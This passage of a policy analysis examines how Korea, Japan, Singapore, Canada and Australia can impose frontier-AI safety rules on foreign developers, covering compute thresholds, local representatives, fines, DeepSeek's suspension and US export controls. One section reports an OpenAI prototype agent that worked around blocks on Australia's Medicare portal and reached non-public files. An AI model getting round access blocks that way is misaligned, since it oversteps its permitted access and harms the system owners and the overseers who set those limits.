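Compute and general benchmark scores would both make decent filters. The EU's act already uses compute partly in this way, and benchmark scores are public and would have picked out Kimi K2.5. Korea could get much of the benefit by requiring only one of its three conditions, instead of all three, for models that a competent institute has found dangerous.

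Japan comes nearest of the four to catching dangerous capabilities, because its November outline starts from what a provider's AI could do. But the outline is not law, it sets no levels, and the phrase "could play a central role" expresses a concern more than it provides a test. Korea has the strongest rule in force, and Kim Sung-won's bill would move it towards Japan's approach by letting the state designate dangerous models. Canada's bill had one useful power, which would have let the minister order the withdrawal of a dangerous system. Singapore has only the suggestion in its 2024 framework that governments might set risk thresholds.

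Australia may go further than all four countries. According to Kim Dong-won (김), it plans to require independent evaluation of frontier models and create a dedicated regulator, but it has not yet decided which models will qualify.

### What evidence would settle the dispute

No one has yet run the same tests for dangerous capabilities on a few dozen open and closed models with known training compute, then counted how many of the dangerous ones fall below 10^26 operations. Epoch AI has compute estimates but compares them with scores on general tests. AISI and CAISI have hacking scores, but their comparisons leave out compute.

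The evidence on cyberattacks suggests that Korea's threshold of 10^26 operations can miss dangerous capabilities. Epoch AI estimates that Z.ai used 4.4 × 10^24 operations to train GLM-4.7, which it released in December 2025. GLM-5.2, released six months later, would have needed about 23 times as much computing to reach the threshold. That is possible but unlikely, so GLM-5.2 probably falls outside Article 32, even though it has the hacking ability of February's frontier models.

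It is less clear whether that level is dangerous enough to matter, because AISI saw some of its largest jumps in capability in April, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If open models stayed four to seven months behind, one should have matched those two between August and November 2026, though AISI cautions that the gap may not predict this. If tests show that such a model exists and was trained with less than 10^26 operations, Choi will be right, at least about cyber risk. If open models have stalled, or need more than 10^26 operations to catch up, the threshold will look much better than it does now. Loss of control and help with biological weapons would need separate studies.

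Evidence is also needed that high test scores lead to real harm. Polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos in June and September 2026 found no detectable rise in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident, despite the stronger models released this year. But three months is a short time, and a survey of individuals may miss attacks on companies. Governments could learn more from incident reports that named the model an attacker used, its training compute if known, and its earlier test scores.

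## Can these laws be enforced against developers abroad?

A well-drafted definition is of little use to a regulator who cannot make a developer do anything. A regulator in Seoul needs several things before it can deal with a company whose engineers, records and computers are in another country:

- a law that covers what the company does outside Korea;
- a person or office in Korea that can receive an official order;
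- a way to get information that only the developer holds;
- a sanction that costs the developer more than complying would;
- a way to cut off the service if everything else fails.

A law can easily be written to cover conduct abroad, and governments often apply their laws to foreign acts that have effects at home, as competition authorities do with companies that fix prices overseas. Enforcing the law abroad is much harder. A Korean inspector can't enter an office in San Francisco without American consent, and American courts have traditionally refused to collect other countries' fines. The other measures on the list therefore depend on what the developer has in Korea or wants from it.

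### Korea's clause on conduct abroad

Article 4 extends the AI Basic Act to acts outside Korea that affect the Korean market or users in Korea. In *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?* (이, 2026), Lee Soo-kyung, a lawyer at the firm Hwawoo, takes this to mean that a foreign company cannot avoid the act by keeping its servers and staff elsewhere if it offers its service in Korean or earns money from Korean users. Lee has ordinary commercial services in mind, and the clause is very broad when applied to a service like a chatbot subscription.

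It fits an unreleased model badly. If a model still in training broke into a Korean ministry's website, the ministry would be a victim but hardly a "user" in the act's sense, so officials would have to argue that the break-in affected the market. A court might accept that, but it is a weak basis for an urgent demand to a foreign laboratory. Kim Dong-won reported that Kang Ji-won, the lawyer who raised the problem of the bank's internal software, also said the act lacks procedures for deciding who is responsible, and for compensating victims, when an AI acting on its own causes an accident.

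### The domestic representative

Article 36 of Korea's AI act requires foreign AI companies above a certain size to appoint a domestic representative, a person or firm with an address in Korea that deals with the science ministry on their behalf. The requirement is modeled on Korean telecoms and privacy laws, which already made large foreign internet companies name a local contact.

Korea's Fair Trade Commission will soon enforce a similar duty to appoint a Korean representative under the e-commerce law (Lee Min-hyung, 2026, *Apple, Google, OpenAI face tighter FTC scrutiny over Korean representative rule*). Under either law, a company needs a representative if it meets any one of the tests.

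| Test | AI Basic Act | E-commerce law, from 21 January 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total revenue in the previous year | At least 1 trillion won (about $751 million) | The same, counted worldwide |
| Revenue from AI services | At least 10 billion won (about $7.5 million) | No such test |
| Korean users in the last three months of the previous year | An average of 1 million a day | An average of 1 million a month |
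| Past conduct | The ministry has fined the company for defying an order | The company broke the law, caused or probably will cause serious harm to consumers, and received an order to hand over material |

The leading American developers easily exceed the AI revenue threshold. A weaker won can push a smaller company that is near the threshold over it, because the ministry converts foreign revenue at the year's average exchange rate.

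Lee Soo-kyung lists three tasks for the representative: submitting the results of the Article 32 safety work, asking the ministry to confirm whether a system is high-impact, and supporting the Article 34 measures for high-impact systems, which includes checking that the documents are current and accurate. The representative need not be Korean but must be able to communicate in Korean. The company must report the representative's name and contact details to the ministry and publish them online. If the representative breaks the law while doing these tasks, the act treats the breach as the company's own.

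That last rule is the most useful part, since a company can't blame its representative. The weak point is that the representative's tasks don't include answering questions in an investigation, and the act doesn't require it to know anything about the model. Korea's privacy regulator ran into this problem with its own version of the rule when it found that 16 foreign companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had Korean subsidiaries but had named a law firm or another company as their representative. A law firm can accept a letter, but it has no authority over the engineers. Since October 2025 the privacy law has required companies with a Korean subsidiary to name that subsidiary, and the regulator recommended that the 16 switch.

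The AI act has no such requirement. Cho In-cheol of the ruling Democratic Party and other lawmakers proposed one in May 2026, in a bill that would give priority to Korean subsidiaries and require a named contact who can be reached at all times.

### Who has appointed one

By 7 August 2026, more than six months after the act took effect, Anthropic was the only foreign company that had both appointed a representative and completed its report to the ministry, according to ZDNet Korea. Google had filed an application and was supplying missing material. OpenAI had not finished the process.

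ZDNet Korea reported that Anthropic had opened a Seoul office in June and was building a local team that covers policy as well as sales. *오픈AI, 보안 이어 '안전' 韓과 협력 강화* (박, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with Korea's AI Safety Institute on 17 June, covering the safety of frontier models. The memorandum built on an agreement OpenAI had signed with the science ministry in October 2025.

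People in the industry told ZDNet Korea that the big companies had been talking to the ministry since before the act took effect and saw no urgent need to file formally, so the delay doesn't look like defiance. Some may be waiting for Cho's bill, which could change whom they have to appoint. The ministry replied that informal contact is no substitute, because users as well as officials need an address they can look up. It planned to meet the main foreign companies before the end of the year to press them on this. An official also said that a company whose head office abroad runs the service needs a representative for that office, even if it has a Korean subsidiary.

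The companies' explanation is believable, but the delay is still discouraging. Appointing a representative is the easiest duty in the act because it costs very little and doesn't require companies to disclose anything about their models. If large companies put that off for half a year, the ministry should expect more trouble when it asks for safety test results.

The Fair Trade Commission has taken a firmer line. It explained its guidelines to Alibaba, Temu and OpenAI at a meeting on 28 October, and an official said it would immediately investigate companies that fail to comply. It is allowing a three-month adjustment period, but the appointment deadline of 21 January still stands. By spring, Korean consumers with complaints about ChatGPT subscriptions may have a better legal route to OpenAI than officials with concerns about the model itself.

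### What refusal costs

Article 40 lets the science minister demand documents, and send officials to a company's premises, when the minister suspects a breach or receives a complaint. If there is a breach, the minister can order the company to stop or correct it. These powers are adequate for a Korean company, but officials can't reach the premises that matter at a foreign one, and the minister has to rely on its willingness to hand over documents. Article 43 sets fines for three failures: not giving users the required notice, not appointing a representative, and not obeying an order to stop or correct a breach. It sets no fine for refusing to produce documents. To penalize a refusal, the minister would first have to issue an order, which would require some evidence of a breach.

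The highest fine is 30 million won. At the exchange rate Lee Min-hyung uses, that comes to

30 million won × ($751 million ÷ 1 trillion won) ≈ $22,500

OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion, or

$13 billion ÷ (365 × 24 × 60) ≈ $24,700 a minute

A company of that size takes in enough revenue to cover the act's largest fine in about 55 seconds. Revenue has grown since, so it would now take less time.

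| Penalty | Amount | Time for a company with $13 billion a year to earn it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Korea's AI act, for not appointing a representative | 20 million won (about $15,000) | 36 seconds |
| Korea's AI act, maximum | 30 million won (about $22,500) | 55 seconds |
| Japan's planned bill, maximum | 100 million yen (about $628,000) | 25 minutes |
| California's SB 53, maximum for one violation | $1 million | 40 minutes |
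| Korea's privacy law, 3% of revenue | $390 million | 11 days |

Canada's failed bill would have allowed fines similar in size to those in the last row of the table. Korea's fine for not appointing a representative is also flat. Lee Soo-kyung points out that Korean fines normally rise with each repeated offence, whereas the decree sets 20 million won for both the first failure and the third. She presents this as severe, since no company gets a lighter first penalty. It is severe for a startup, but a large developer could treat it as a fixed annual charge for not having a representative.

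The ministry is not collecting even these amounts yet, because its grace period on fines runs until at least 22 January 2027. The delay makes sense for small firms, but it also covers the industry's richest companies. Officials could have limited it to firms below the threshold for having to appoint a representative.

A small fine can still matter if the publicity hurts the developer's business. An order against a foreign developer would be front-page news in Korea, and banks and ministries might hesitate to sign contracts with that developer. This effect is hard to measure because the ministry has never publicly issued such an order.

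### The privacy regulator and DeepSeek

Korea used its privacy law to get a foreign AI service changed at least once before its AI act took effect. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, launched its chatbot app in Korea in January 2025. On 31 January the Personal Information Protection Commission wrote to the company's head office to ask what data the app collected and where the data went. Several ministries blocked the app on their work computers over the following week. DeepSeek named a domestic representative on 10 February and admitted four days later that it had paid too little attention to Korean privacy law. It agreed to the commission's recommendation to suspend the app while it made changes. From the evening of 15 February, Koreans could no longer download the app from Apple's or Google's app store.

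The commission reported on 24 April that DeepSeek had passed personal data to three companies in China and one in the United States without users' consent. It had also sent the text users typed into the chatbot to Volcano Engine, a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance. DeepSeek had stopped sending that text two weeks earlier, and the commission told it to have the text already sent destroyed. By then the company had published a privacy policy in Korean and given users a way to keep their text out of its training data. Downloads resumed on 28 April, and the commission imposed no fine.

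The Korean privacy commission's enforcement against DeepSeek worked in less than three months, even though the company had no office in Korea. It helped that DeepSeek wanted Korean users, and that Apple and Google, which control the app stores, do a great deal of business in Korea and have good reason to cooperate with its regulators. The commission could also threaten a fine of up to 3% of revenue, and it could find the breach by watching where the app sent its traffic.

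The suspension was far from complete, though. People who already had the app could keep using it, and DeepSeek's website stayed open to everybody. The case also provides little evidence about frontier risk, because traffic records can show that a chatbot sends data to Beijing but not whether its model could help someone attack a power grid.

The science ministry would find it harder to do the same under the AI act. It could order a company to stop a breach, but the act gives it no express power to make app stores or internet providers cut off a service. It would have to rely on persuasion, or on another agency with stronger legal powers.

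### An agent in Australia's Medicare portal

Australia is a middle power with no frontier developer of its own, and in 2026 it had to deal with a foreign AI that no Australian had chosen to use. On 18 June, an OpenAI model researching public spending on medicines came to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service portal, which publishes figures from Australia's public health insurance scheme. The site blocked some of its requests, but the model worked around the blocks and reached both public and non-public files, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). The model was a prototype still in training, AFP reported in The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). OpenAI had signed its safety agreement with Korea's institute on 17 June, the day before the incident.

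The damage was slight. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the model obtained no personal details, and his deputy, Richard Marles, said the data consisted of totals that the government has since published. OpenAI said the incident was unintentional.

The delay alarmed ministers more. OpenAI told the government only in September, at least ten weeks after the event, in a message to a general email inbox that staff check once a day. OpenAI bears much of the blame, but its use of that inbox also suggests a gap on the government's side, and Korea's rules have the same gap. Requiring a domestic representative gives the government an address for the developer, but the developer still has no duty officer to call when its model has broken into a ministry.

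In late September the Australian government ordered departments to review the security of their outdated computer systems, as CNA reported in *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). It also commissioned a rapid review by the prime minister's department, the signals intelligence agency, the Australian AI Safety Institute and others. The prime minister's release of 10 November attributed the incident to "a rogue AI agent" that had "infiltrated government websites", including the Medicare portal, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government published the review's 18 recommendations that day and accepted all of them. It withheld the report itself, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. The department has since published a full text, *Rapid Review into Australian Government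 arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, which calls the case an early real-world example of the risks and governance problems of advanced AI.

Two of the review's recommendations bear directly on foreign developers. It said the government should consider compulsory reporting, within a fixed time, of AI that misbehaves or carries out a cyber incident on its own. It also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence, under which a company could be guilty if its model did something harmful and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Hacking offences usually require that somebody meant to break in, and it would be difficult to show that anyone at OpenAI did. Several Australian experts had called for a prosecution. When a reporter asked Albanese whether OpenAI had escaped charges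 because it had not technically broken the law, he gave no direct answer.

On the same day the government announced a separate plan for a law on frontier developers, with six duties:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment;
- take responsibility for managing a model's serious risks;
- allow independent evaluation of models;
- report incidents quickly;
- publish a safety and security framework;
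- keep up with standards as the government revises them.

A new regulator would enforce the duties with "significant penalties", and Australia's AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent evaluations. On paper, this is stronger than anything in force in the four countries. The first duty covers development, so it should apply to a prototype in training. Korea's Article 32 probably doesn't cover such a prototype because it uses the word "provides". Compulsory evaluation would also give Australia's institute the access that the director of Korea's institute is still asking for.

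Much depends on details the government hasn't settled. It describes frontier companies only as the developers of the most technologically advanced models, with no compute threshold or capability test. It has set no penalty amounts and no date for the bill. The Prime Minister of Australia's statement *Meeting of National Cabinet* mentions national AI laws by early 2027, but the framework it describes concerns data centres. On 20 November the regulator was still only a plan, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026). The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked who would be qualified to do the testing.

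The plan also may not survive intact. Researchers at ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, point out that the same government recently abandoned mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI with almost no explanation, after two and a half years of consultation. The Queenslander's *Good cop, bad cop* (2026) describes the government as trying to punish poor safety standards without putting off investors. It will face that tension again when it has to specify the size of a fine.

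According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), the announced duties would apply to frontier companies that operate in Australia. That would cover OpenAI, which is helping to build a very large data centre on the edge of Sydney and so has something in the country that a court could reach. It may not cover a laboratory with no Australian customers whose agent gets into an Australian server in the same way. A rule based on market presence misses harm that agents do over the open internet in countries where their developers have never done business. The failure-to-prevent offence might cover such cases on paper, but to enforce it Australia would still need the company's executives or money to come within its reach.

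### Models that anyone can download

DeepSeek had published the trained parameters of its R1 model in January 2025 under a licence that lets anyone copy, change and run them. While the app was missing from Korean app stores, anyone in Korea with enough hardware could still download R1 and run it. Running it locally would even have solved the privacy problem, because the text that users typed would have stayed on site. But attackers in Korea could also still use the model for anything that attackers elsewhere could.

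Each of the regulator's tools fails once a model can be downloaded. Publishing the files on a website probably affects the Korean market, so Article 4 may well apply. But a developer that only gives its weights away may have little revenue, and it has no count of its Korean users, so it can stay below the first three thresholds for appointing a representative. The remaining test applies only after the ministry has fined the developer, which is difficult if there is nobody in Korea to fine. The developer also has no record of what people do with the model, so a demand for information about misuse would produce very little.

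The biggest problem is withdrawing a model after its weights have been released. When a company runs a model on its own servers, an order to stop takes effect for every user the same day. A developer that has released weights can delete its own page, but not the copies other people have saved. The state could block the site that hosts them, but the best-known one, Hugging Face, also carries a huge number of harmless models that Korean researchers use every day, and copies would soon appear elsewhere. Australia's proposed duties would face the same difficulty. A developer could comply with an order to fix a dangerous flaw by publishing a corrected version, but users could keep running the old one.

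A government can still regulate the organisations that run these models on its territory. It could require a hospital, a power company or a bank to:

- record which model and version it runs, and where the files came from, since someone may have tampered with a copy;
- test the model for its own purposes before using it, because the original developer's safeguards may be missing;
- limit what an agent can reach, and keep logs of what it does;
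- replace a version when a national institute finds a serious flaw in it;
- name the model when it reports an incident.

Governments can be stricter with themselves. Korean ministries needed no new law to keep DeepSeek off their work computers in 2025.

Governments could also control access to computing power. The largest open-weight models need a server with several expensive chips, and many organisations rent one from a cloud provider. A government could require providers on its territory to check who rents large amounts of computing power and to cut off customers who use it for attacks. This would not stop attackers who run smaller models on a single good desktop computer or rent from a provider in another country.

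Korea would struggle to enforce the act against deployers instead, because a bank that downloads a Chinese model and runs it internally may not count as an operator. If it doesn't, and the developer is also out of reach, nobody would have duties under the act. Cho's bill would not fix this, since it only tightens the rules on representatives.

Rules for deployers also depend on deployers being willing to be found. A hospital will fill in the forms, but someone who downloads a model to attack the hospital won't. Against that person, the state has to rely on ordinary criminal law and whatever repairs the hospital has made to its systems.

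## Can a small market insist on its rules?

Unlike a Korean hospital, a foreign developer can stop serving Korea, so a government may hesitate to enforce a rule even when it has the power to.

Sceptics of national AI rules build their case on that choice. A developer compares what a rule costs with what the country is worth to it. Let R be its yearly revenue there, m the share it keeps after running costs, and C the yearly cost of complying. P is the cost of the precedent, since other governments may copy a demand that has worked once. The developer is better off leaving if

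C + P > m × R

Suppose an AI company earns $200 million a year in a country and keeps 30%, or $60 million, as profit. It would not leave over a safety report that costs $5 million to write. It might leave over a rule that costs $10 million a year to follow if it expected ten other countries to copy the rule, because complying in all eleven would cost $110 million a year, more than the profit it would lose by leaving.

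The developer also has milder options, such as launching late, selling only an older model or switching off a feature. Local firms then work with worse tools than their foreign competitors and complain to their own government. Officials don't know the developer's margins, so they can't easily tell a bluff from a real threat.

Supporters of binding rules accept this reasoning but dispute the figures. A developer that already writes a safety framework for California spends little more to send it to Seoul, and a duty that already exists elsewhere sets no new precedent. The revenue at stake is also growing. *Anthropic Lands in South Korea Amid Fallout from Mythos Export Controls* (Yoo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's head of international business called Korea one of the world's fastest-growing markets when the company opened its Seoul office. Governments are also large customers, and Google runs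 data centres in Japan.

Korea's Samsung and SK hynix make most of the advanced memory used in AI chips. This looks like the strongest source of leverage, but it is hard to use. Restricting memory exports would hurt two of Korea's largest companies and invite retaliation, and a government is unlikely to accept that over a missing safety report.

### Meta and Canadian news

Meta has withheld part of its service from Canada for more than three years. Canada's Online News Act required Google and Meta to pay publishers for links to news. Google agreed to pay 100 million Canadian dollars a year, while Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada from August 2023, according to law professor Michael Geist's *From Making Web Giants Pay to Paying Media Giants* (2026).

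Publishers suffered most of the harm. Parker, Ross and colleagues (2024) found in *Old News, New Reality* that, a year into the ban, Canadian outlets had lost 85% of their engagement on the two platforms and 43% across all social media. The French edition, the Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Vieilles nouvelles, nouvelle réalité*, reports that 212 local outlets, about 30% of those previously active on social media, had become inactive there.

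Meta seems to have lost much less. Pixel Envy's *Preliminary Findings on the Effects of Meta's News Ban in Canada* reports that the same researchers had found no change in engagement with political pages and groups on Facebook after the ban. *When Journalism is Turned Off*, by Parker, Park and colleagues, reports that six months into the ban, about a third of Canadians still said they used Facebook or Instagram for information on politics and current affairs.

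Ottawa now appears to be looking for a way to end its dispute with Meta over the Online News Act. On 2 December Unifor, a large trade union, wrote to the culture minister, Marc Miller, about reports that the government had been close to exempting Meta before trade talks with Washington fell apart in August. The union wants any deal to bring in at least as much as Google pays (Unifor, *Standing up for the Online News Act*, 2026). Miller won't discuss the talks with Meta (Global News, *Talks with Meta ‘confidential’ following reports of possible deal, Miller says*, 2026). Meta's policy director in Canada, Rachel Curran, told Politico that trade talks would "very likely" resolve the matter. Heer (2026), in *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act*, reads her remark as a pressure tactic. The 2026 federal budget provides about 1.5 billion Canadian dollars for culture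 and news, which Geist takes as a sign that the government has largely given up on making the platforms pay.

The sceptics are right that Meta has held out against Canada's law for years, by dropping a feature that earned it less than the law would have cost. But it stayed in Canada and kept its users and advertisers there, and Google paid under the same law. The law also required a large new payment every year, whereas an AI safety duty mostly requires work that developers already do for other governments.

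A developer can't remove a model's hacking ability as easily as Meta removed news from Facebook, because the same skill makes the model good at writing and repairing software. A closer parallel would be for a developer to go on selling its older models in Korea but withhold any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It would avoid Article 32 and keep much of its Korean revenue. Korean banks would lose the best tool for finding their own weaknesses, while attackers abroad could still use the model against them. Withholding a frontier model can therefore leave a country less safe than if it had no rule.

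### The tax Canada dropped

A government applied the pressure in the dispute over Canada's digital services tax. The tax covered large companies' revenue from online marketplaces, advertising, social media and the sale of user data. It applied retroactively to revenue earned since 1 January 2022, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department of Finance announced repeal of digital services tax*. The first payment was due on 30 June 2025.

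On 27 June Donald Trump broke off trade talks with Canada because of its digital services tax. Two days later Champagne, by then finance minister, announced that Canada would withdraw the tax in anticipation of a wider trade deal, according to the Department of Finance Canada's *Canada rescinds digital services tax to advance broader trade negotiations* (2025). Reuters' *Canada rescinds digital services tax to advance stalled trade talks with US* (2025) reported that the announcement came hours before the tax was due to take effect.

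More than 70% of Canada's exports go to the United States, so tariffs could cost Canada far more than the tax would have raised, and no company had to threaten to leave. The sceptics' formula compares one company's costs and revenue and ignores what the company's home government can do on its behalf. Canada's concession restarted the talks, which were supposed to produce a deal by 21 July 2025. In November 2026 Curran was still saying the two countries might reach an agreement after the American midterm elections.

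The case shows that Ottawa will give up a digital law for the sake of trade. It is weaker evidence of whether Washington would fight an AI safety law as hard. A tax that falls mostly on American companies is easy to portray as taking American money, but a duty to report safety incidents is harder to attack that way because California imposes one too.

### Washington's objections to Korea

Korea has faced American objections to both its AI act and its platform rules. In late 2025, CCIA, an American technology lobby, criticized the act's draft enforcement decree. It argued that the decree's threshold of 10^26 operations would mostly cover American developers and exclude Korean and Chinese competitors. It said this could breach Korea's commitments under World Trade Organization rules and its free trade agreement with the United States. It gave DeepSeek-V3 as an example of a capable Chinese model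 that would fall below the threshold.

The technical part of that complaint is correct, as Kimi K2.5 shows. The legal part is weaker because the threshold applies to every developer, and American companies are the ones caught only because they train the largest models. But trade law can treat a neutral rule as discriminatory if its effects are lopsided, so Korea can't simply dismiss the charge. The lobby wanted Korea to judge models by their capabilities instead. Korea's AI Safety Institute would then need access to closed models, which American developers might find more intrusive than the present rule.

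CCIA also conceded that the duties for very large models were "not onerous" and matched what the industry already did voluntarily. Because the lobby opposed the rule, this concession is the best available evidence that complying with Article 32 costs little.

The lobby asked the ministry to pause enforcement for at least six months, preferably a year, and the ministry's grace period matched that request. The lobby also asked the ministry to put the three conditions for large models into binding text, and the final decree contains them. Yet the ministry kept the compute threshold. Korean startups also wanted more time, so American pressure may not explain the delay.

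The United States has pressed Korea more directly on platform rules than on its AI act. In a joint fact sheet of November 2025, Korea promised the United States that its digital laws, including platform regulation and charges for network use, would not discriminate against American companies. On the AI act, the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* says the Korean market "remains attractive" and advises American firms to plan for the law before they enter. The difference makes sense because platform rules can change how a company makes money, while Korea's AI duties mostly require documents and notices.

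### Nineteen days without Mythos and Fable

The most serious loss of AI access in the four countries so far came from American export controls, not their own laws. On 12 June 2026, the US government sent Anthropic an export-control directive covering Mythos 5 and Fable 5, its two most advanced models. The company would need a licence before giving any foreign person access, wherever that person was, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company shut off both models for every customer but left its other models running, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

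Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, but it disagreed that this flaw justified recalling the model. S&P Global (2026) reported that a senior Commerce Department official later told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that none needed to. In late June the US government let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5 again (techpartner.news, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). It then lifted the controls, and Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

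The four countries lost different things.

Samsung Electronics, SK hynix, SK Telecom and Korea's state internet security agency had just joined Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic lets selected organisations use Mythos to find flaws in their systems. They lost access to Mythos before they had used it much, according to Asia Business Daily's *Export Controls on Mythos Impact Korea's Project Glasswing Participation*. Two days after the order, the science ministry was still trying to establish the facts.

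**Japan.** The finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said on 2 June that the government and some financial institutions had obtained access through an agreement with the US Treasury, according to the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026). On 16 June she said that Tokyo had received no precise official explanation of the suspension, according to an agency transcript. She was more worried that Fable's three days of worldwide release had already increased the danger from attackers. By 24 June she had found substitutes. Google had offered the three largest banks a tool that finds and repairs software flaws, and OpenAI was already supplying its own, she said, according to another agency transcript.

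Singapore's government had little to lose, because in May it had no access to Mythos and knew of no local bank that did, according to Tech Wire Asia. When a member of Parliament asked how the country would secure access to frontier models, the digital ministry answered that they met only a small part of demand. It said geopolitics and export controls would keep affecting access, so Singapore should diversify its suppliers and make the most of what it could get (MDDI, 2026).

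**Canada.** Prime Minister Carney used the shutdown to argue for more suppliers, saying "it is never a good idea to have one option" (Associated Press, 2026). He compared dependence on a few models to the links between banks that spread the 2008 financial crisis, according to The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*. Cohere promoted its own models as an alternative, The Logic reported.

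The episode weakens the case for regulating developers lightly to keep access to their models. Korea had a binding AI law and Japan had avoided one, but both lost access on the same day. Japan's good relations with the US Treasury brought it a private assurance that the service would resume, but the controls ended for everyone at the same time.

The order also showed that a middle power can enforce a rule requiring access to models for testing only if the developer's government allows it. If Korean law had required Anthropic to let the country's AI Safety Institute test Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic would have needed a US government licence to comply, because the institute's staff are foreign persons under American law.

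The harm was modest, partly because the ban was short and covered two models from one company. Katayama could turn to Google and OpenAI within days, which suggests that one developer's withdrawal would be bearable as long as its rivals stay. But both are American, so an order covering all three companies would have removed them too.

Such an order would also hurt the United States by undermining Washington's plan to sell American AI abroad, as Kerry (2026) argued in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*. Analysts told Fortune (2026) that buyers would look at Cohere, France's Mistral and Chinese open models. The risk of losing these sales gives foreign customers some collective influence, though it didn't stop the June order.

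### Should a country that is behind slow down?

In September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies said publicly that AI could advance beyond human control, which set off a debate in Korea about whether to slow development. Bae, the science minister, said on 16 September that Korea was not in a position to slow down. According to Park Jong-jin (박), Bae wanted the country to take responsibility for its speed by making AI safe enough to justify that speed. His plans included a home-grown foundation model, a free chatbot for every citizen, a model specialised in security, and a national frontier model.

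At the presidential committee's seminar on 1 October, Kim Sung-hoon of the AI company Upstage similarly argued that slowing down at home would lock in the gap with the big foreign companies and deepen Korea's dependence on them, Seo Hyo-bin reported. Ha Jung-woo, the committee's vice-chair, proposed speeding up the testing and control of AI instead of slowing its development, according to Park Jong-jin (박).

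A pause by Korea alone would barely reduce the danger, because the models that worry people most come from elsewhere. Korean firms would also buy more foreign AI during the pause.

Hardly any of the rules in dispute would slow a Korean developer. Stricter enforcement of Article 32 would affect foreign laboratories first, since Korean models have been too small to be covered. A right to test foreign models would not burden Upstage, and a larger budget for the safety institute would not delay any training runs. Bae's comparison between leaders and followers is an argument against a pause, but it doesn't justify weak supervision of the leaders.

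Nearly everybody can make the same argument. An American company can say that it must not slow down alone because China won't, and a Chinese company can say the same about America. If each accepts its own version, nobody slows down, even if all would prefer that everyone did. The Korean position is therefore a reason to seek a joint agreement, and Bae's principle would commit Korea to joining one if the leaders did.

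### National models as insurance

Carney's call for more options and Bae's plans both assume that a country with its own models has more say. Asia Business Daily's *Korea Scrambles Over 'Mythos' Export Controls... Sovereign AI Gains Momentum* reports that, after the June order, Choi Byungho of Korea University predicted that Washington would use AI models as bargaining chips. Choi urged Korea to develop its own models for cyber defence while using American ones as much as it can.

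A national model does let a ministry keep summarising documents and answering citizens' questions if a foreign AI service disappears. Building one also trains engineers who could later work for a regulator or a safety institute, bodies that struggle to hire such people.

As a fallback, a national model is weakest at finding software flaws, which is where the June order hurt most. Korean companies joined Glasswing because Mythos was unusually good at this, and a national model some way behind would miss flaws that an attacker with a better model could find. It would also depend on foreign supplies, since most developers train on American-designed chips, which Washington already controls. For ordinary work, a ministry could download an open-weight model at a fraction of the cost, and nobody could switch it off. But many governments would not trust a Chinese model with sensitive work, which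 is a fair reason to pay for a domestic one.

A national model gives a government little influence over what OpenAI or Anthropic does. Officials might stand firmer when a foreign developer threatens to leave, but the developer's own incentives change only if local customers would really switch. A national model can also weaken regulation, because a ministry that funds a national champion has a reason to keep its safety rules light. In Korea, one ministry already does both the funding and the regulating.

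Some of the money Korea plans to spend on AI performance and infrastructure next year would do more to address frontier risk if it went to testing. Moving 0.1 per cent of it, about 6 billion won, would increase the country's safety budget by a fifth.

### What would settle the dispute

No developer is known to have left any of the four countries over an AI safety duty, but none of the four has yet pushed hard to enforce one against a company that refused to comply. The sceptics' prediction that developers would leave is therefore untested. DeepSeek's return to Korean app stores in 2025, after it changed its privacy practices, is slight evidence against that prediction.

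Korea and Japan are a natural comparison, because both are rich Asian markets but only Korea has had binding AI duties since January 2026. Researchers could record when each major model and feature launched in the two countries, and whether the Korean version lacked anything. If Korean launches fell months behind from 2026 on, that would be good evidence for the sceptics. If they didn't, that would be weaker evidence against the sceptics, because Korea's ministry has barely enforced the law.

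A stronger test could come when Korea's grace period ends. The ministry could then order a large developer to hand over its Article 32 results, and observers could see whether it complied, stalled or withheld its next model. Japan's planned bill would provide another test, with larger fines for the same companies. It would also help to know how much each developer earns in each country, because without that figure a government can't tell whether its market is worth $60 million or $600 million a year to the company.

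## Can smaller countries do more by acting together?

A developer that can easily accept losing one small market may be less willing to lose ten. Smaller countries can also gain influence without making threats, by using the documents and safeguards that larger jurisdictions have already obtained from developers, or by sharing the work of testing. Korea, Japan, Singapore and Canada already do some of both, but none of them has joined a group that sets common conditions for selling AI in member countries.

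### Borrowing from Sacramento, Albany and Brussels

Developers write many of their safety documents because California or the EU requires them, and New York will add its own requirements in January. Some of these documents are public, so officials in Ottawa can read them as early as officials in Sacramento can, but the rest go to a single regulator.

| Document | Where the duty comes from | Who can read it |
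| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety framework | California; New York from 2027 | Anyone, apart from passages the developer blacks out |
| Transparency report on each new model | California; New York from 2027 | Anyone |
| Summary of a model's training data | EU | Anyone |
| Full framework and risk report on each model | EU code of practice, for companies that signed it | The Commission's AI Office; the public may get a summary |
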